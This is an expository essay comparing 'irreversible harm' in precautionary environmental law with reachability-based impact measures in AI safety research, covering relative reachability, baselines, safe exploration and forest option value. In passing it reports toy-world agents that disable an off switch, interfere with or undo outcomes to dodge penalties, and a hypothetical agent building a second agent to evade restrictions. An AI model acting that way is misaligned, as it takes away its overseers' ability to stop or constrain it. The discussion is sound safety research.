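# Irreversible harm in precautionary law and in reachability-based AI impact measures

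## What lawyers and AI researchers mean by an irreversible change

An irreversible change is, roughly, one that nobody can undo, as when a species dies out, a glacier disappears or a vase breaks. Environmental law gives such changes special weight, and so does one branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, which aims to have machines carry out tasks without doing lasting damage. The idea appeals to both fields for much the same reason. People often have to act before they know everything that matters, and it can look easier to recognise that a change is permanent than to work out how bad it is.

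Regulators and AI designers are uncertain about different things, though. A regulator deciding about a new pesticide usually lacks scientific knowledge of whether it causes harm, how much, and to what. The designer of a household robot may fully understand the physics of the house and still not know which of the thousands of things in it the owner would mind losing. Because the regulator mostly lacks knowledge of facts and the designer mostly lacks knowledge of values, a concept that helps one of them may not help the other.

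### "Serious or irreversible damage"

The best-known legal text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In such cases, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for governments to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Lawyers call this rule the precautionary principle, although the drafters wrote of a precautionary "approach".

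The rule has a threshold and a consequence. The threshold is that the threatened damage must be serious or irreversible. Read literally, either is enough, so the rule covers an enormous spill that nature would clean up within a decade, and also a small permanent loss that nobody would call serious. The consequence is milder than the principle's reputation suggests, because Principle 15 removes only one excuse for delay. A government can still object that a measure costs too much for what it achieves or is beyond the country's capabilities. The United Nations (1992) adopted the declaration as a non-binding intergovernmental text.

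Other versions of the principle do not depend on irreversibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the Rio wording with a statement from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met to define the principle. Their version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, recommends that measures "should be taken", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio threshold therefore keeps a rule about uncertainty from applying to every suspected harm.

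Legislators have widely copied or adapted the filter. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes nearly the same sentence from the United Nations climate convention and a San Francisco ordinance. He also points to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to discuss "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Courts have had to apply that phrase to actual projects. Yet none of the Rio Declaration's 27 principles defines "irreversible", and what counts as serious or irreversible damage is the first puzzle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists about these texts.

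The Rio Declaration names the environment as the thing to protect, and its words "damage" and "degradation" already express disapproval. An official who applies Principle 15 therefore knows what sort of thing is at stake and that the change would be for the worse. Irreversibility only distinguishes some kinds of damage from others. AI researchers have used the concept for more than this.

### The vase and the omelette

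Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number assigned by a rule that a designer writes. Designers write this rule about the task and seldom mention everything else in the room, so an agent that earns nothing for leaving a vase intact has no reason to do so. A side effect is a change, such as a broken vase, that the agent causes although its task did not require it.

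*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Left to itself, the agent breaks both the vase and the eggs, and neither change can be reversed. It could walk around the vase with only a short delay, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The designer wants the agent to leave the vase intact and still break the eggs.

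A flat ban on irreversible actions cannot do this, because it would rule out the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward at every step, based on how far the world has moved from a comparison state, called the baseline. The designer can scale the penalty up or down. In an invented example, the short path is worth 1 point more than the detour, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking something carries a penalty of 5. The agent then walks around the vase and breaks the eggs. If the designer multiplies the penalty by twenty, the agent does not break the eggs either, so it makes no omelette. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world, for use in a penalty like this.

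The penalty in this calculation does not distinguish eggs from vases. Breaking the eggs is worthwhile only because a person assigned 50 points to the omelette. The hope is therefore only that people will say what they want done and the penalty will cover what they forgot to mention.

To measure how far the world has moved, the researchers describe it as a set of states, each a complete configuration of the modelled world. In a toy grid world, a state might consist of the agent's square, the position of a box, and whether the vase is whole. An action takes the world from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. Reachability measures how surely and how soon the best available course of action leads from one state to another. It is 1 if the world is already in the target state and 0 if no course of action ever leads there. Otherwise, each step needed to get there reduces it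 by a fixed proportion. If every step multiplies it by 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.35. Without this reduction, reachability is the best achievable chance of ever arriving at the target state.

If a vase breaks in a world without glue or shops, the reachability of every state with a whole vase falls to 0. An action is irreversible in this model if it leads to a state from which the agent cannot get back to the earlier one. This definition doesn't require anyone to tell the agent that vases are pretty or expensive. Krakovna and colleagues average such losses of reachability over all states to get a measure they call relative reachability. They want to avoid penalising each possible disruption by hand or fixing in advance which features of the world matter, because that takes a great deal of human input and is unlikely to scale to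 complex environments.

A method is value-agnostic if it needs no information about what people value, and value-light if it needs some, but much less than a full account. A robot that avoids making states unreachable, whatever those states contain, aims to be value-agnostic. A robot whose owner has told it to "worry about the furniture and ignore the dust" is value-light, because it has some information about the owner's values but still does not know how the owner would trade a chair against an hour's delay.

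### Every act is irreversible under some description

Strictly speaking, no change can be undone, because time runs one way. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked, and who can never get the afternoon back. If a government delays a drilling project in Alaska for five years, people can never have the oil in those years, though they may get it later. Here the cautious choice causes the irreversible loss, so a rule against all irreversible losses would count against both drilling and waiting, and could not help a government choose between them.

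The same thing happens in the AI researcher's model if the designer includes the time in the description of each state. "Vase whole, three o'clock" is then unreachable from "vase whole, one minute past three". Reachability still has a value for each pair of states, but every action, including standing still, leaves the agent unable to return to any earlier state.

Even without a clock in the state, an exact description can make a minor change count as irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues use a toy world in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing the box down leaves it stuck in a corner. Pushing it right looks harmless, because the agent can push it back. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, and since its position is part of the state, it has not restored the original state. Both pushes therefore count as irreversible. Most people would say that only the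 box in the corner is stuck, because they care about the box and not about which side of it the agent is on.

Descriptions can also be too coarse. If a description records only that the room contains some furniture, the robot can smash much of it without doing anything that counts as irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, require that a definition neither make every change irreversible just because time flows nor make every change reversible just because someone could undo it with unlimited time, energy and resources. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible Loss*, offers a narrower conception in reply to the objection that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible. A usable concept has to ignore some differences between the original state and the restored one. It is easy to agree to ignore the time on the clock or the exact position of every speck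 of dust, but harder to agree about the box, and harder still about a forest that has grown back with different trees.

### Thermodynamic, medical and economic senses

Part of the confusion arises because "irreversible" has different senses in different fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. For each, he identifies the domain it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative, that is, whether calling something irreversible only states a fact or also passes judgment on it.

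In physics, irreversibility is associated with the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system (loosely, its disorder) does not decrease. Uffink recounts in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* that Max Planck and others took the law to express the irreversibility of all natural processes. On that reading, a cooling cup of tea is as irreversible as an extinction. This may be good physics, but it raises the same problem as the tennis player's afternoon, because a sense of the word that covers every natural process cannot serve as a threshold for special precautions.

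In medicine, many definitions of death refer to an irreversible loss of brain function. Cole (1992), in *The reversibility of death*, argues that this condition is ambiguous, and that recent definitions rely on a weak reading to let doctors be certain a patient meets it and on a strong reading to end everyone's duty to keep trying to revive the patient. Egonsson (2009), in *Death and irreversibility*, adds that the possibility of reversal always depends on circumstances, which seems to make death itself relative. For example, a stopped heart that a hospital team could restart may be impossible to restart on a mountainside. Egonsson thinks this relativity might even be desirable in a policy criterion.

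Economists commonly call a decision irreversible when undoing it is possible but would cost too much. A country can take down a dam, but it does not get its money back, and the valley may need a century to recover. Economists apply the word more to commitments and investments than to physical processes, and whether it applies depends on prices and budgets as well as on nature.

Environmental scientists draw on several of these traditions. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that rely substantially on the notion and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of them. They conclude that irreversibility is a neutral concept in thermodynamics but has become a "thick" one in research on environmental change, which is philosophers' term for concepts, such as cruelty,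 that both describe and evaluate. The review is good evidence of how scientists write, but it does not settle whether the evaluation can be removed. Buhr and colleagues also identify a descriptive use, in which a change is irreversible if returning to a certain baseline is impossible. An AI researcher could accept everything in the review and still hope to compute irreversibility in this descriptive sense alone.

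### What a judgment of irreversibility needs

The descriptive use suggests a working definition in which a change is irreversible if nobody can later restore a specified earlier condition within set limits on time and cost. Someone has to specify the condition and set both limits, and anyone who wants to act on the judgment must also decide how much weight to give the loss.

Whether a change can be reversed depends partly on how the earlier condition is described. If the owner of the broken vase wants something that holds flowers, a replacement from the shop restores the earlier condition completely. If the vase was her grandmother's, no replacement will do, and perhaps careful gluing won't either. Sunstein (2018) makes the same distinction in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*. He writes that some losses are irreparable because nothing can bring back the earlier state of affairs, and others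 because what people can do "is not enough", a judgment that depends on the description.

Limits on time and cost depend on whose time and money are involved, so Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party. On their definition, a change is irreversible for a party if its effects last at least as long as that party's lifetime and the party cannot acquire the means to undo them. A new law can be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government that passed it. Pols and Romijn study 99-year leases of land in Tanzania to foreign investors, which may not be irreversible for the country but certainly are for the smallholders who farmed there. Climate scientists also tie "irreversible" to a stated time scale.

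The weight given to a change is the hardest part to leave out. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. He argues that an account of irreversible loss needs a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations, although he grants that nobody knows which conceptions of the good those generations will choose to live by. An irreversible change need not be a loss. Pols and Romijn mention education, which may well be a lasting improvement. Their definition of "irreversible" also includes part of the weight, since it requires the destruction of something the party has reason to consider non-substitutable, or the creation of something without a functional equivalent.

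A reachability penalty meets these demands by default. The model's list of states provides the description, the shrinking factor and the available actions serve as the limits, and every state receives the same weight. The disagreement starts over whether these defaults amount to having no view about values or having a rather odd one.

There are three main views of why irreversibility deserves special attention. On the structural view, irreversibility is a fact about which states the world can still reach, and a machine could in principle compute it without knowing what anyone values. Sunstein takes the second view from environmental economics, where irreversibility matters because it reduces flexibility, and people who may learn more later have reason to give something up now to keep their options open. He takes the third from environmental ethics, where irreversibility matters because something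 irreplaceable is lost, which has no adequate substitute even though its value is not infinite.

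## The case that irreversibility can be measured without knowing what people value

The structural view starts with examples like chess. A pawn cannot move backwards, so every pawn move rules out some positions for the rest of the game. Someone who has learned the rules but does not know that the players want to win can still work out which positions those are. On the structural view, the rest of the world differs from chess mainly in having more complicated rules. Whether a smashed vase can be made whole again depends on glue, skill and physics, not on whether anyone liked it.

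A designer's job would be much easier if irreversibility could be measured from the rules of how the world works alone. An agent can learn those rules by acting and observing the results, and it can correct its mistakes with further observation. Information about values has to come from people, who disagree, forget to mention things and struggle to put what they care about into a formula. The view is only that irreversibility can be measured. It doesn't imply that all irreversible changes are bad, and the designer still decides how much weight to give irreversibility.

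### Keeping a way back

Early work of this kind concerned robots that wreck themselves while learning. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar things, and many exploration algorithms simply favoured states that the agent had rarely visited. They assumed an ergodic world, meaning one in which some course of action leads from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems are not like this. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own. (A Markov decision process is the standard model in this field. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and rewards.)

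Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy was to restrict the agent to δ-safe plans. A plan is δ-safe if a robot recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all large cases. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it sometimes rules out moves that were safe enough.

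The researchers tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre map of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5, so it could enter craters it couldn't leave. Its score was how much it reduced uncertainty about the heights on the map in 15,000 steps. Without the safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With δ at 0.98 it scored 7,680, at 0.90 it scored 12,660, and at 0.70 it scored 35,975. Some caution therefore helped the rover explore, but the most cautious setting, 0.98, did far worse than 0.70. This is the most convincing case for the structural view, because the rover could avoid getting trapped using only the height map and the slope limits, without being told that craters are bad, although the researchers still had to choose δ.

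What an agent can reliably reach depends on what it knows as well as on what is there. In one of their small examples, a robot has two possible maps and thinks them equally likely. Each map shows a way back from a certain spot, but by a different route, and the robot would not know which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe because no single return plan works on both maps. Still, the missing knowledge is factual, and more exploration could supply it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) addressed this problem for a rover that doesn't know beforehand which moves are safe. The rover starts from a few places known to be safe and cautiously expands that set, with similar guarantees of return and less computation.

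*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns two policies, or rules for choosing an action in each state. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting conditions. Before the agent carries out an action, it checks the reset policy's estimate of how well a reset would go afterward. In the simplest case, this is the probability that the reset would succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent treats its state as irreversible and calls for a person to reset everything by hand.

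In simulation, this saved human work by reducing the number of manual resets. On a puck-pushing task, the agent needed half as many resets as an ordinary learner and eventually earned the same reward. For a cheetah learning to run on top of a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues admit that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a robot that breaks a wine glass does more harm than one that pushes a block out of its reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, which would tell the agent something about what people value. The designers also wrote the reward for resetting. For the cheetah, this reward depended on such things as its distance from the starting point and whether it was standing, so the designers had already decided which differences from the original state to ignore.

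### From one state to all of them

Both methods protect the way back to a single starting condition. A designer who imposes that as a strict rule gets no omelettes, and one who turns it into a penalty runs into another difficulty, which the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues bring out. In symbols, the reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, and "max" selects the policy that does best. N is the number of steps this policy takes to get from x to y. Since N may depend on chance, E is the average over the possible outcomes. Each step multiplies reachability by the discount γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and the outcome contributes 0. For example, if the best policy reaches y in two steps half the time and otherwise never reaches it, then with γ = 0.9 the reachability is 0.5 × 0.81, or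 about 0.41. Undiscounted (γ = 1), it is 0.5.

The simplest penalty measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state, unreachability is

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γ = 1, this is 0 when the agent can certainly get back and 1 when it can't get back at all. Relative reachability takes every state into account:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

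S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum Σ runs over every state x in S. For each x, the formula compares how reachable x would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now. If x has become less reachable, the loss enters the sum, and if it has become more reachable, the entry is 0, so gains never make up for losses. With either measure, the agent's reward at each step becomes

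r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the chosen measure for the state that the action leads to, and β is the weight of the penalty.

A room with n vases shows why the extra states matter. Suppose the model records only which vases are broken. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 2^n states. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach every state by breaking vases. Once it has broken k of them, those k stay broken, and it can reach only the 2^(n−k) states that include this damage. With undiscounted reachability and a baseline in which all the vases are whole, the agent has lost access to a share 1 − 2^(−k) of all states, which is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three and almost exactly 1 for a hundred.

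Unreachability equals 1 in all of these cases, because one broken vase already makes the baseline impossible to restore. After the first breakage the penalty cannot rise, so the agent has no reason to avoid smashing the other ninety-nine if they are in the way. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault magnitude insensitivity. Relative reachability only partly corrects it. The second vase adds 0.25 to the penalty, the third adds 0.125 and the tenth adds about 0.001. The formula therefore does not match the judgment of an owner who thinks ten broken vases are roughly ten times as bad as one.

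Krakovna and colleagues work through the two-vase case with different baselines, and the score for the same broken vase changes. If the agent has broken one vase and both are whole in the baseline, the measure is 1/2. If only the other vase is broken in the baseline, the measure is 1/4, because the only state the agent has lost is the one in which the vase it broke is whole and the other is broken.

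### The choice of baseline

The obvious comparison is with the starting state, as in the reset methods. This works as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can otherwise fail, using a toy example in which a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the person eats the sushi, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable. If the agent is penalised for this loss relative to the starting state, it has a reason to push the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. The researchers call this interference.

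To avoid it, they can compare the actual state with the one that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi without the agent, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. In another toy world, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Once the agent has rescued the vase and collected the reward, a discounted measure penalizes it at every further step, because "vase broken" is now a few steps away, whereas in the baseline the vase would already be broken. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

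The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by using the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its *latest* action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent would incur a penalty for putting it back. But comparing only the current state with the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole just after the action, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline, and compare them as they unfold.

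All this assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. In a toy world, it is an action that leaves the agent where it is. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash, and a penalty measured against a crash would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a more sensible default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

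This is a gap in the structural case. The restaurant's dynamics imply that the states with sushi will become unreachable, but not that the person is entitled to eat it or that a robot should answer only for the losses it causes. The baseline adds an assumption about responsibility. Most people would call that a value judgment, though it is general enough that a designer need not make it again for each vase and each dish.

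### The 2018 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure in these two worlds and in the world where a box blocks the agent's way. They used tabular Q-learning, a simple method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

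The agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and revised this whenever it saw one state lead to another. But the designers gave it a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They also scored each run with a performance function that represented what they really wanted, which the agent could not observe. The scores were rescaled so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the test was meant to catch.

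Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the Sushi world, 0.98 in the Vase world and 0 in the Box world, where it took the short path and pushed the box into the corner. The table shows the results with each penalty, using the form of relative reachability defined above, which counts only losses.

| Measure and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | passes | passes | fails |
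| Unreachability, inaction | passes | fails if discounted | fails |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | fails |
| Relative reachability, starting state | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | passes | fails if discounted | passes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |

The results in the Box column confirm the argument about magnitude. Unreachability counts both pushes as irreversible, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the harmless one. Relative reachability does give the agent a reason, because once the box is in the corner, every state with the box somewhere else is unreachable. Attainable utility, a related measure based on goals instead of states, did equally well in the Box world.

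The Sushi and Vase columns show only whether a penalty *creates* bad behaviour, because an agent with no penalty already behaved well in those worlds most of the time. Only the Box world tested whether a penalty prevents damage, so the positive evidence from 2018 is rather thin. One of the passes is also misleading. Under the unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone only because it could not restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Krakovna called this an artefact of the toy world in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

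In a further test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalized for gains as well as losses left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every change also discourages the agent from improving anything. The facts about which states the agent could reach were the same under both rules, and someone still had to choose which rule to use.

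The other obstacle was the number of states, because the exact method computes reachability between every pair of them. A room with twenty vases has about a million states and so about a trillion pairs. The researchers said the exact measure was not practical beyond toy grids and suggested using a smaller set of representative states.

### What the penalty weight adds

The weight β sets how much the penalty for lost states counts against the task reward, and the dynamics don't determine its value. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the highest average score on the hidden performance function over the last 100 episodes. Because that function represented the designers' true preferences, the table describes penalties that the researchers had already fitted to those preferences.

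So the choice of β did bring in some information about what people value, but not much. A choice among eight numbers carries at most three bits of information, and no setting of β can specify that the position of the box matters and the agent's own position doesn't. Tuning β could bring out the merits of a good measure, but unreachability scored 0 in the Box world even with the best of the eight settings.

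Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, introduced a method that gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach one particular state. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They set β, the weight on the extra reward, to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. They could find this value using only the task reward, without a hidden score, which a designer releasing a robot into an unfamiliar house would not have.

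They tested it in harder worlds, some of which contained coins that vanish when collected, so no agent could complete its task there without irreversible actions. In a world with two coins and two boxes, an agent whose penalty depended only on returning to the starting state caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no penalty. The exact version of the new method caused none in that world, in the Box world, or in a world with a vase on the shortest path, but it ran out of memory with three coins and three boxes. In that larger world, an approximate version using a small neural network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an unpenalised agent. In these worlds, at least, a designer could set β sensibly without a score for side effects.

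Whether the rule works elsewhere depends on how much irreversible change the task requires. Suppose the omelette from the earlier example, worth 50 points, needs six eggs, and a seventh fragile object, a vase, stands on the short path to the stove. Going around the vase loses the agent 1 point. If the designer applies the penalty once, to the finished job, the six eggs produce a loss of 1 − 2^(−6), or about 0.98. The highest β that still permits the omelette is then just under 51. Breaking the vase adds only 1/128 to the loss, which reduces the score by about 0.4 points. The detour would reduce it by more, so the agent breaks the vase. A designer could avoid this outcome with a different measure or task reward, but the invented case shows how the shrinking increments and the choice of β can together leave the vase unprotected.

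In the 2021 interview, Krakovna described a practical way to set β. The designer starts with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowers it until the agent begins to act. She called this ad hoc and warned that one step down might skip the range in which the agent is both useful and careful. That range was wide in the Box world, but nobody knew whether it would be wide in more complex worlds. She expected designers in practice to tune β in simulations similar to the place where they mean to use the agent. Somebody would then have to decide whether the simulated results were acceptable, which again takes some knowledge of what people mind.

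*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility, but replaces the fixed weight with one that a program adjusts while the agent runs. The method comes with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees make the weight less arbitrary, but only once someone has decided what counts as a violation.

### What became of the idea

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues, who developed relative reachability, gave up the stepwise baseline, which had come out best two years earlier. In their counterexample, an agent leaves the house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the coming damage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase,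 so it gains nothing by closing the door. If the comparison is instead with a world in which the agent never acted, closing the door reduces the penalty.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose. Rescuing the vase was the purpose, and opening the door was only a means. They rely on the task reward to make this distinction. If the designer rewards every state in which the vase is whole, instead of the single act of taking it off the belt, the agent no longer has a reason to put the vase back. Relying on the reward for this is reasonable, but it requires the designer to specify the task's purpose more clearly.

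In the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues defined interference formally. A penalty creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task would do better by departing from the default course of action. They proved that their method, with a suitable baseline, creates no such incentive in environments without randomness. The question remained open for environments with randomness. For example, if a visitor knocks over a vase on one day in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on that day and avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. It cannot do both by comparing its effects with an average day.

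The inaction baseline that the 2020 paper recommends also has problems. Krakovna remarked in the interview that the longer an agent is active, the less its world resembles one in which it never acted. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing changes from long ago may do severe harm, since people will have made decisions that rely on those changes. They see some merit in a compromise that covers a limited period, so that a robot closes the door behind it but does not try to reverse what it did years earlier.

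A reachability measure also depends on who must be able to reach the states. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward as based on the agent's *own* ability to complete tasks. If a robot can mend porcelain and its owner can't, a broken vase may count as nearly reversible. Naiff and Goel discuss this reliance on the agent's own abilities in the case of an agent that builds a second agent to get around its restrictions. Doing so can evade a rule against increasing one's own abilities, because the rule does not cover what the second agent can do, but it does not evade a rule against *reducing* them, which is a point in favour of relative reachability.

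Krakovna made a larger concession in 2021, when she was asked whether an impact measure could be independent of what humans want. She said that a measure both value-agnostic and useful was probably not possible. She thought human preferences would have to enter through the description of states, and perhaps also through weights on them. She still saw value in the research, because a separate penalty for impact might be easier to interpret than one large learned account of everything people want. Naiff and Goel also hold that a measure of impact needs a specification of what is relevant to humans. They borrow an example in which a machine's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The example counts most against measures that add up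 physical differences. It applies to reachability only if the model's states record the orbits, and the formula does not specify whether they should.

By 2026, researchers were applying the idea to agents built on large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. These agents act by calling software tools that send messages, book flights or delete files. Nobody can list all the possible states of the world they operate in, so a measure can't average over those states, and the newer proposals grade actions instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions the agent can compensate for only with some loss, and actions it cannot compensate for at all. It observes that once an agent has taken an action of the third kind, no algorithm can avoid the loss. People can reduce such losses only by changing the tools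 or the order of work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until later.

A defender of the structural view could point out that whether a booking system has a cancellation function is a fact about the system. *POLAR* (2026) computes a score by searching for actions that would reverse what the agent is about to do. An exact inverse receives a weight from the annotations that accompany the tools. An action that only compensates receives that weight reduced by a second weight for the loss, and an action that permanently uses something up scores 0. If the basic weight is 1 and the annotations put the loss from a cancellation fee at 0.3, cancelling a flight scores 0.7. A program can carry out the search without knowing what anyone values, but it cannot determine the 0.3 loss that way.

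*Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites learned reset policies and relative reachability as precedents, but its approach relies less on computation than either. It proposes a shared vocabulary and a registry of declared reversibility classes for tools, so that software can look up an action's class before the agent takes it.

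## The case that irreversibility matters as lost flexibility

In the standard economic view, an action's finality is an extra drawback only if the people deciding might later learn something that would have changed their choice.

The best-known version of the argument is in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, which would destroy it for good. They don't yet know the costs and benefits of logging. Claude Henry, like Arrow and Fisher, argued in 1974 that if the authorities will know more later, the choice that leaves them free to change course has value beyond the benefits they already expect from it. Henry called this additional value option value, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option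 value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

### A forest that may turn out to be valuable

An invented example with two periods shows where the credit comes from. If a government clears a forest, the land earns 6 in each period. If it leaves the forest standing, the forest yields 4 in the first period. In the second period, the standing forest will be worth either 12 or 0, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows there turns out to have medical uses. The government can clear a standing forest later, but it can't bring back a cleared one.

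Clearing now earns 12 in total. If the government preserves the forest and has to choose again in the second period without having learned anything about the plant, keeping the forest and clearing it are each worth 6 on average, so the total is 10 and clearing at once is better. If the government learns about the plant before it chooses again, it will keep the forest when the forest is worth 12 and clear it for 6 when the forest is worth 0. That averages 9, which brings the total for preserving to 13. Being able to act on the news adds 3, which is enough to make preserving the better choice.

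If the forest were worth at most 6, the government would lose nothing by clearing it in the second period, whatever it learned. The news and the option would therefore be worthless, even though clearing the forest would be just as irreversible as before. The table adds a third case, where the best outcome is 20.

| Best outcome for the standing forest | 6 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
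| Preserve, then choose without learning | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Preserve, then choose after learning | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Value of the option | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the best outcome rises from 12 to 20, the government stands to lose much more by clearing the forest, but the option is still worth 3. At 20, the government would keep the forest even if it learned nothing, so it gains from the news only by being able to clear the forest if it turns out to be worthless. Option value therefore measures how much the government gains from being able to change its mind, not how bad it would be to lose the forest. It matters most when the alternatives are otherwise close.

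Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. If clearing is irreversible, the government should clear the forest at once only if

B₀ + p × Bₓ / (1 + r) > 0

B₀ is what clearing gains over preserving in the first period. Bₓ, which is negative, is what it gains in the second period if the forest turns out to be valuable, and p is the probability of that outcome. The discount rate r reduces the weight of later benefits. In the main version of the example, B₀ is 2, Bₓ is −6, p is one half and r is zero. The left side is 2 − 3 = −1, so the government should wait. If it could undo the clearing at no cost, it would only need B₀ to be positive, so it would clear the forest and restore it if necessary. The difference between the two tests, 3, is the option value. Dasgupta points out that the argument doesn't assume a dislike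 of risk, so a government that cares only about averages should still wait.

The answer depends on the discount rate. If r is 50 per cent from one period to the next, clearing and waiting are equally good. When the periods are thirty years apart, that is only about 1.4 per cent a year, and a government with a higher discount rate should clear the forest. How much to discount later benefits is partly an ethical question.

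### What the decision-maker expects to learn

The new information can be about values as well as plants. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, include the possibility that people will learn how highly a later generation values an ecosystem. If a society controls pollution and its descendants turn out not to care, they can start polluting again. If it doesn't, and they care a great deal, it may be too late to save the ecosystem. This makes option value attractive to anyone who has to act before knowing what is valuable, though they still need a range of possible valuations and some idea of how likely each one is.

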